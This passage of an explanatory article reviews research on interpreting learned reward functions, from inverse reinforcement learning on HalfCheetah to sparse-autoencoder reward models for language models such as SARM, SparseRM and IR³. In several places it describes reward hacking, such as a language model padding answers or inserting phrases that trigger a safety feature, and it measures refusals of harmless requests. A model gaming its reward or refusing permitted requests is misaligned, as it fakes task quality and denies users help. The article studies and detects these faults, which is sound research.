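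In the video game Seaquest, Michaud and colleagues used a saliency map to show that the learned reward relied mostly on the score display. When they removed the display, the reward became much noisier. But a policy trained on this noisier reward earned 58% as much as one trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was present. The saliency map correctly indicated that the reward would change, but not how the change would affect the policy. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods can highlight many irrelevant changes and are not guaranteed to reveal every problem.

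A short formula makes both steps easier. Its derivatives serve as a saliency map that holds for every state, as in the expression for s₂ above. Anyone can also test the formula on an invented state by substituting numbers. But predicting the policy's behaviour is as hard from a formula as from a network.

Later researchers have tried to make complex rewards easier to read. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) explains a reward by showing how it would change if the agent had taken a different path. The explanations were informative but did not make the reward fully understandable, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work. In *GRACE* (2025), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues use a language model to write the reward as code and improve it through an evolutionary search that compares it with expert trajectories. Code can express conditions that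 a polynomial cannot, and people can run and check it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other readable forms, including binary trees and finite state machines.

### Equally short formulas with different meanings

A readable formula may be one of many that explain the behaviour equally well. Potential-based shaping is a standard way to produce others. It takes any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward to

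r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over a long trajectory, each potential that one step adds is subtracted by the following step, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state. The policy can't change its starting state, so shaping never changes which policy is best, even if the physics changes. The misleading reward for places A and B in section 1 is an example, with a potential of −10 in B and 0 in A.

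HalfCheetah's true reward for running forward is (x′ − x)/0.05, the distance gained in a step divided by the step's duration. Take the potential Φ = −x/0.05 and the discount factor of 0.99 that Baimukashev and colleagues used:

(x′ − x)/0.05 − 0.99x′/0.05 + x/0.05 = 0.2x′

A reward for velocity therefore becomes a reward for position. For a robot that starts at x = 0, runs at a steady 7 m/s and never stops, both rewards add up to 700. The first formula suggests that the robot is trying to run fast, and the second suggests that it is trying to be far to the right. Changing the physics would not show which formula is correct, but changing the discount factor could.

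HalfCheetah's state leaves out the x-coordinate by default, so the method could only find the velocity version. Using only features of the current state also rules out most shaped rewards, because shaping usually makes the reward depend on the next state. As in section 1, these restrictions reduce ambiguity without adding evidence.

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) use shaping to make rewards easier to read. Their method searches for the potential that makes the reward as close to zero as possible in most situations, or as smooth as possible over time. In a grid of 100 squares, they took a simple reward for reaching a goal, shaped it with three different potentials, and recovered something close to the original each time.

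The method worked less well on rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences, which remained noisy in the grid. In a second task, driving a car up a hill, the learned rewards became much simpler but stayed noisy. Jenner and Gleave conclude that these rewards contained real errors and were not just complicated versions of the true reward. They also note that shaping can make training easier or harder, so two equivalent rewards may produce different policies in practice.

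Jenner and Gleave's method mainly looks for rewards that are zero in most situations, whereas feature selection looks for rewards with few terms. They point out that the better kind of simplicity depends on how people will view the reward. Having mostly zeros helps if people see the reward for individual moves, while having few features helps if they see which features matter.

### Short in one set of coordinates

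The number of terms also depends on the choice of coordinates. The penalty (x − 1)² expands to three terms, x² − 2x + 1. If position is measured from x = 1 instead, using y = x − 1, the same penalty has one term, y².

The HalfCheetah formula is short partly because of this effect. Rescaling subtracts an average from each variable, so a product of two rescaled variables becomes up to four terms in the original variables, and a product of three becomes up to eight. If none of the averages is zero and no terms cancel, writing the same reward in the original variables takes 28 terms plus a constant instead of 12 terms.

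The count of 12 terms therefore depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on how simple the expert's goal is. A filter that starts from the original variables may also choose different features because its candidates would differ. Anyone interpreting the result should choose coordinates with clear meanings before selecting features, and check whether the main conclusions hold under a different choice.

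### How the expert runs and what it is rewarded for

The true reward does not include height, tilt, vertical velocity or leg angles, so most of the learned formula probably describes how this expert runs. For example, an expert that has learned to run smoothly will have low vertical velocity, so penalising vertical velocity helps the learner match the expert.

This makes no difference on flat ground, where fast running and smooth running go together, but it would matter if someone added hurdles. The true reward doesn't penalise jumping, so an agent trained on it would learn to jump if that were the fastest way forward. The learned reward would penalise the vertical movement of every jump, and might favour an agent that stops at the first hurdle. A reader who took "avoid vertical movement" for one of the expert's goals would also wrongly expect the expert to avoid jumping.

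### Can people understand learned rewards?

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, give three reasons why showing people a full list of features and weights might fail. The list may have too many features to think about at once, the features may mean nothing to the reader, or the reader may understand every feature and still be unable to work out the best plan.

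They proposed four tests of understanding. People would describe how the robot makes decisions, pick the relevant features from a list, choose the best of several trajectories, and demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. A perfect demonstration scores 1 on the last test. If the best possible trajectory is worth 10 and the person's is worth 8, the score is 0.8.

In the experiments in Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), rewards with more features increased people's workload and reduced their understanding. This is direct evidence that short feature lists are easier to understand. Showing people the reward itself worked well for both simple and complex rewards, although the researchers had expected demonstrations of behaviour to work better for complex ones.

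*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested 124 people on an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps of what the agent was paying attention to, some saw bars that split its predicted reward into types, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both did better than the control group by a statistically significant margin, so the reward bars were apparently not enough on their own.

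These results do not transfer directly to the HalfCheetah formula. Sanneman and Shah's plan covered rewards that are linear in their features. The HalfCheetah reward is also linear if each of its 12 terms counts as a feature, but many of those terms are products of two or three variables, and a reader has to work out their combined effect before making a prediction. Grouping features is one way to make this easier. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) treats grouping as a trade-off between how much information a summary keeps about the features and how accurately someone could predict the reward from it.

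A more practical test is whether an explanation helps people correct a wrong reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes such a study with a real robot arm. Participants know that the arm should keep a mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid a laptop and people. The arm asks for new demonstrations, sometimes with an explanation based on its features. The researchers then run maximum entropy IRL on the new demonstrations and measure how much the reward improves. The same design could show whether a short polynomial helps people find mistakes.

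### Explaining behaviour and finding a goal inside a policy

Even a correct and readable reward may describe only how a policy behaves, not what it is trying to achieve. The formula in section 1 gives a reward that fits any policy that assigns every action a nonzero probability, and Shehab and colleagues use a version that also covers policies that change over time.

Suppose a robot replays a fixed list of torques with a little random variation. It has no goal and doesn't respond to its position, but its behaviour is exactly optimal for some reward. The existence of a reward that fits is therefore no evidence that a system represents a goal. A short reward that fits is better evidence of some regularity in the behaviour, since most arbitrary policies would need a long one, but the regularity could come from physics or habit rather than a goal.

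The HalfCheetah policies are neural networks with two layers of 256 units, which turn the state into torques using over 70,000 numbers. Training uses the reward to adjust these numbers, but the finished network never receives the reward as an input. It may contain something that corresponds to "run forward", or only a collection of reactions that together produce running. To tell the difference, someone would have to find a quantity in the network that tracks the supposed goal, change it, and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

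Editing the learned formula requires training a new policy, so the experiment shows which behaviour the formula produces but not what the original expert's network contains.

Predicting what a policy will do next may not require finding a goal inside it. A learned reward is more trustworthy if it predicts behaviour in situations that weren't used to learn it. For example, a reward for forward velocity predicts that if someone pushes the running robot backwards, it will regain its balance and speed up again. A robot that replays a fixed list of torques would continue through the list and probably fall over. If the short reward repeatedly made correct predictions about pushes, slopes and heavier legs, it would be a useful description of the policy, whatever the network represents.

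Failures would need more careful interpretation, because a trained network does not work out a new plan when the physics changes. It might fall on a steep slope even if it was trained on exactly the reward in the formula. A fairer test would also retrain the expert on the slope with its true reward, then compare the result with a policy trained there on the learned reward. Shehab and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their tests with walls and sticky cells, and it is possible for HalfCheetah because the true reward is known.

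## Does the idea carry over to reward models for language models?

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers usually train it on preferences. Someone picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model to score the chosen response higher. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring the first response is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

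Persistent correlations are a problem for language model reward models too. If people prefer longer answers because those answers tend to contain more information, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. The language model will then pad its answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

A short list of readable features would make such faults easier to find, but text doesn't come with one. A pendulum's state is three numbers with known meanings, while a response is a string of words with no variable for honesty or sound reasoning. Language models convert text into numbers called activations, but a single activation rarely has a clear meaning. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, uses 4,096 activations per layer for each token (a word or part of a word). Adding all the pairwise products, as Baimukashev and colleagues did for simpler states, would give about 8.4 million candidate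 features that nobody could interpret.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns a large dictionary of features and describes each list of activations with only a few of them. It has two parts:

- **Encoder:** z = TopK(W(x − b))
- **Decoder:** x̂ = Vz + b

Here x is the list of activations, and W, V and b are learned in training. The encoder computes a value for every feature in the dictionary, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, the values 0.1, 2.3, 0.4 and 1.7 become 0, 2.3, 0 and 1.7. The decoder then approximates the original activations from the remaining values. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, so it needs no labels. Researchers hope each feature will represent one recognisable pattern in text.

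Zhang, Shi and colleagues used this idea to build a reward model called SARM, which they describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). They built it in three steps:

1. They ran Llama 3 on 50 million sequences of web text and trained an autoencoder on the activations halfway through the network. They used only the last token of each sentence, where they expected to find the meaning of the whole sentence.
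2. They removed the later layers and the decoder, and attached a linear reward head, which computes r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.
3. They froze the encoder, then trained the reward weights and the remaining layers of Llama on a dataset of about 80,000 preferences.

SARM's reward has the same form as the linear rewards in section 1, with the autoencoder's features in place of speed or lane. But SARM learns from preferences instead of demonstrations.

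Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages that activated each feature and asked it to describe the feature. One that GPT-4o linked to harmful advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. These signs make sense, but the descriptions are loose. One example passage for the "ethical considerations" feature only offers further help, and a sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match concepts people care about.

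### Few active features, many weights

"Sparse" has a different meaning here from the one in earlier sections. In this invented example, each response activates two features:

| Response | Active features (activation × weight) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | Arithmetic (3 × 0.5), clear layout (1 × 0.2) | 1.7 |
| Polite refusal | Refusal (2 × 0.3), apology (1 × 0.1) | 0.7 |
| Insulting reply | Insult (4 × −0.8), joke (1 × 0.1) | −3.1 |

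Two terms explain each score, but the reward function has six weights, so anyone who wants to know what it rewards in general has to read all six.

The gap is much wider in SARM. The dictionary has 16 times as many features as there are activations, and k is 3/64 of the number of activations. For Llama 3 8B, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192, or 0.3%, are active on any one response. Top-k selection limits how many features describe a response, but it doesn't set any reward weights to zero. Even an explanation of one score can have 16 times as many terms as the HalfCheetah formula in section 7.

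The statistical case for small feature sets depends on having few weights, or weights with a small total size. It doesn't apply to SARM, which fits 65,536 weights to about 80,000 preferences while also adjusting around 4 billion parameters in the layers below.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model with the opposite kind of sparsity. It measures how often each autoencoder feature is active on preferred and on rejected responses, then keeps the 128 features most typical of preferred responses and the 128 most typical of rejected ones. Like the filter in section 2, this method scores each feature separately, but it uses real preference labels.

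Each of the 256 features has a direction, which is its column in the decoder. Liu and colleagues measure how closely a response's activations line up with each direction. They use these measurements, rather than the features' activations, as inputs to a small neural network that combines them into a score. The measurements are rarely zero, so nearly all 256 contribute to every score.

| Reward | Features used overall | Features active on one input | How they combine |
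|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah formula | 12 | Usually 12 | Weighted sum |
| SARM, from Llama 3 8B | 65,536 | At most 192 | Weighted sum |
| SparseRM | 256 | Usually 256 | Small neural network |

SparseRM is closer to feature selection in the earlier sense, but its neural network takes away the additive score that makes SARM readable.

### SARM's benchmark results

RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model ranks good responses above bad ones. The largest version of SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 overall, compared with 72.5 for a 27-billion-parameter reward model, 72.3 for GPT-4.1, and 72.2 for a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

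Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model from the project that also compiled SARM's preference data, is a closer comparison and scored 71.8. SARM was ahead in four of the six categories and behind on factuality and safety. About 70% of its total lead came from one category, Ties, which covers questions with several equally good answers. So the autoencoder did not noticeably harm the reward model, but the results are weak evidence of a general improvement.

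Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of active features in a smaller version of SARM:

| Active features per response | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 48 | 62.0 |
| 96 | 62.2 |
| 144 | 62.5 |
| 196 | 62.4 |
| 240 | 62.9 |

The number of active features hardly affects how well the reward generalises, and the top rows, which have the fewest, tend to score slightly lower. Changing the size of the dictionary also made little difference.

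The autoencoder's training mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the encoder in the largest version with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. Training the autoencoder on every token instead of only the last one in each sentence gave 71.5. To isolate the effect of sparsity, they would also need to attach an ordinary linear head to the same shortened model's 4,096 activations.

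### Editing a weight

An additive reward is easy to edit, and Zhang and colleagues tried this with one safety feature. They picked the feature whose activity best separated chosen from rejected responses in a safety dataset, with a scoring method from *SAFER* (2025), a framework that uses a sparse autoencoder to find safety features in existing reward models. They then multiplied that feature's weight by a constant. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of scores for all other responses barely changed.

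Part of this result follows from arithmetic, since increasing a positive weight raises the score of every response in which the feature is active and leaves all other scores unchanged. The experiment also shows that the feature is mainly active on the right responses. But "everything else" combines bad responses to safety prompts with responses to unrelated prompts, so an unwanted rise among the bad responses could be hard to see. The experiment measures only the scores. A language model trained on the edited reward might behave more safely, or it might learn to include phrases that activate the feature.

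### Inferring a reward from two versions of a model

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026, preprint) is closer to inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers a reward from behaviour. It compares a language model before and after preference training, treats the later version as the expert, and looks for a reward that explains how the model's responses changed. It does this without access to the developers' reward model.

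They start from a variant of maximum entropy IRL:

π_E(τ|x) = π₀(τ|x) exp(R(x,τ)) / Z(x)

Here π₀(τ|x) is the probability that the original model gives response τ to prompt x, and π_E(τ|x) is the same probability for the later version. Training has made high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. Calculating Z(x) directly would require summing over every possible response, which is impossible.

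Beigi and colleagues avoid this by turning the problem into a guessing game. For each prompt, they collect one response from the later model and four from the original, and train a network to pick out the one from the later model. If that is response i, the probability of seeing this set of five is

[exp(R(x,τᵢ)) / Z(x)] × π₀(τ₀|x) × π₀(τ₁|x) × … × π₀(τ₄|x)

Only the exponential depends on i, so everything else cancels when comparing the five possibilities:

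P(response i came from the later model) = exp(R(x,τᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(x,τⱼ))

If the network gives one response a reward of 2 and the other four a reward of 0, it assigns a 65% chance to the first.

Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing in this formula. As in section 1, there is one free value per state, but here the prompt is the only state because each response counts as a single action. A robot's reward is much more ambiguous. But R can describe any change in behaviour between the two models, including side effects of training that no one rewarded, so it is limited as evidence of a model's aims in the same way as the rewards in section 7.

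Beigi and colleagues tested the method by training versions of Llama 2 7B on five known reward models and trying to recover each one from about 50,000 pairs of responses. In their introduction, they claim a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every case. But their table gives rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89, and only one of the five reaches 0.89. The ordinary correlations range from 0.86 to 0.91. The "true" reward here is the reward model used in training, which may be a poor guide to what people want.

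They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to the expert's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean they were equally good. On average this was better than training a model to imitate the expert's responses directly (38.5%), but slightly worse than direct preference optimisation (49.6%), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

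### Looking for the features behind a fault

The inferred reward comes from a neural network with 98 million parameters, so nobody can read it directly. Its last layer is linear, R = w·h + b, where h is a list of activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates h as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation fᵢ, plus a constant. Substituting this into the last layer gives

R ≈ Σᵢ (w·dᵢ)fᵢ + constant

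Each feature therefore has a fixed weight, w·dᵢ, and the score becomes additive, as in SARM. The difference is that Beigi and colleagues add the autoencoder after learning the reward, so it can help explain the reward but can't have made it more robust.

Finding a fault requires examples of it. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues calculate its average contribution to the reward on known bad responses, subtract its usual average, and divide by its usual standard deviation. They flag the feature if the result is above 2 and it raises the reward on the bad responses. Suppose the fault is padding:

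| Feature | Average on padded responses | Usual average | Usual standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Helpful detail | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Helpful detail adds more to the reward, but only repetition is unusual in the padded responses, so only repetition is flagged.

Beigi and colleagues then used the total contribution of the flagged features to detect further bad responses. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad response gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

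| Fault | Flagged features | Score from the original reward model | Simple rule for that fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimising a synthetic reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Padding | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The flagged features score best in every row, but they had an advantage because Beigi and colleagues chose them using examples of the same fault. Neither of the other detectors learned from those examples. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples and activations.

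The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples, so someone must already know what the fault looks like, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. Persistent correlations in the examples are again a problem. If all the refusals in the sample concern medicine, the method may flag features for medical topics as well as features for refusing.

The method flagged 22 features for padding, and GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four types, including restatement and unnecessary caveats. GPT-4o based these descriptions only on passages from the bad examples, so a feature for lists of any kind could have been labeled "list-like padding".

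Removing or penalising the flagged part of the reward changed behaviour. With the penalty, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The best competing method reduced refusals of harmless requests to 14.5%. These results are better evidence than the descriptions are that the flagged features were related to the fault.

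### Do sparse features generalise better?

The most thorough test of sparse features on unfamiliar text used a simpler task than scoring responses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are classifiers that predict a property of a text from a language model's activations. The properties included whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" and whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a passage. A reward model does something similar when it predicts whether people would prefer a response.

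The study tested sparse probes on 113 datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Each probe used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes, with an L1 penalty on their weights. These probes are sparse in both senses, because they use few features overall and even fewer are active on each text. The study compared them with five standard methods, including logistic regression, that used the ordinary activations.

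Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse probes to the available methods improved results on new test data. To keep the comparison fair, they used whichever method did best on validation data for each dataset. With plenty of training data, that was a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding sparse probes slightly lowered average test performance.

If the argument for small feature sets is right, their advantage should be larger when data are scarce or noisy, so the researchers tested that too. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. Flipped labels also make validation data unreliable, so in that test they compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression. Sparse probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

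They also changed the test data on eight datasets, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally performed better than the sparse probe on the changed data. The probe for "living room" shows why. Its best feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so the feature's AUROC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 after translation into French. The feature did track the concept, but only part of it, and a probe with few features had little else to rely on.

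Kantamneni and colleagues tested directly whether dropping features removes spurious correlations. For three of these datasets, they started with eight features and asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank them by relevance, with spurious ones at the bottom. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. On the third, they concluded that all eight features were needed. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change in data, so spurious features were probably not the main problem.

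Earlier results from the same project looked more promising. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, reported that sparse probes beat the alternatives in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. With very noisy labels, sparse probes did best on more than 60% of datasets. The researchers' explanation was that a small set of meaningful features has little capacity to fit wrong labels. After running the larger study, they added a note to the top of the post calling the new results "substantially more negative".

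One case still supports that explanation. A well-known dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of its labels. On the disputed sentences, a single autoencoder feature matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. Across all sentences, the feature and logistic regression were about equally accurate.

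Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for sparse probes on a dataset about biological weapons, and Gallifant and colleagues had reported others on safety-related datasets. Both groups combined features from every token in a text, whereas the main study used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined features from every token on 60 datasets, sparse probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But the figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

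SparseRM, which came out later in 2025, is the most favourable evidence from an actual reward model. Liu and colleagues compared several inputs to the small network that produces the score, using Gemma 2 9B and three datasets on safety and truthfulness. The first four rows give the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. The last three give the performance of a language model after training on data that the reward model had helped to filter:

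| | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy with random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy with autoencoder activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy with all ordinary activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Language model, selected directions | 79.9% | 60.4% | 65.2% |
| Language model, all ordinary activations | 78.7% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
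| Language model, no reward model | 78.1% | 58.9% | 62.0% |

The selected directions did no better than the full activations on held-out comparisons, but they did slightly better when the reward model judged text that the language model had written. Liu and colleagues argue that the selected features are more robust to this change in the data. The results fit this claim, but the differences are only 0.3 to 1.2 points. Each safety dataset has about 1,000 test comparisons, which gives a single score a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

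Random directions also came within 3 points of the selected ones, which means much of the accuracy doesn't depend on choosing the right features. The autoencoder's own activations did worse than the selected directions on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to information lost when most values are zero, an explanation that fits the weak results for sparse probes.

To support their explanation, they showed that generated and training responses look more alike when described by the selected directions than by the full activations. But similarity alone is not enough, because a feature with the same value for every response would make all responses look identical and be useless for ranking them.

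They did vary the number of features kept. Accuracy fell when they kept fewer than 128 of each type. Keeping more helped little or slightly lowered accuracy, which they suggest may be due to noisy or irrelevant features. This is the trade-off described in section 4, but the best total was 256 features, far too many for a person to take in at once.

A more direct test would be to add an L1 penalty to SARM's 65,536 reward weights, increase the penalty step by step, and record how many weights remain nonzero and how well the reward ranks responses. Repeating the ranking test on responses from a language model trained on each reward would show whether rewards with fewer nonzero weights are harder to exploit.
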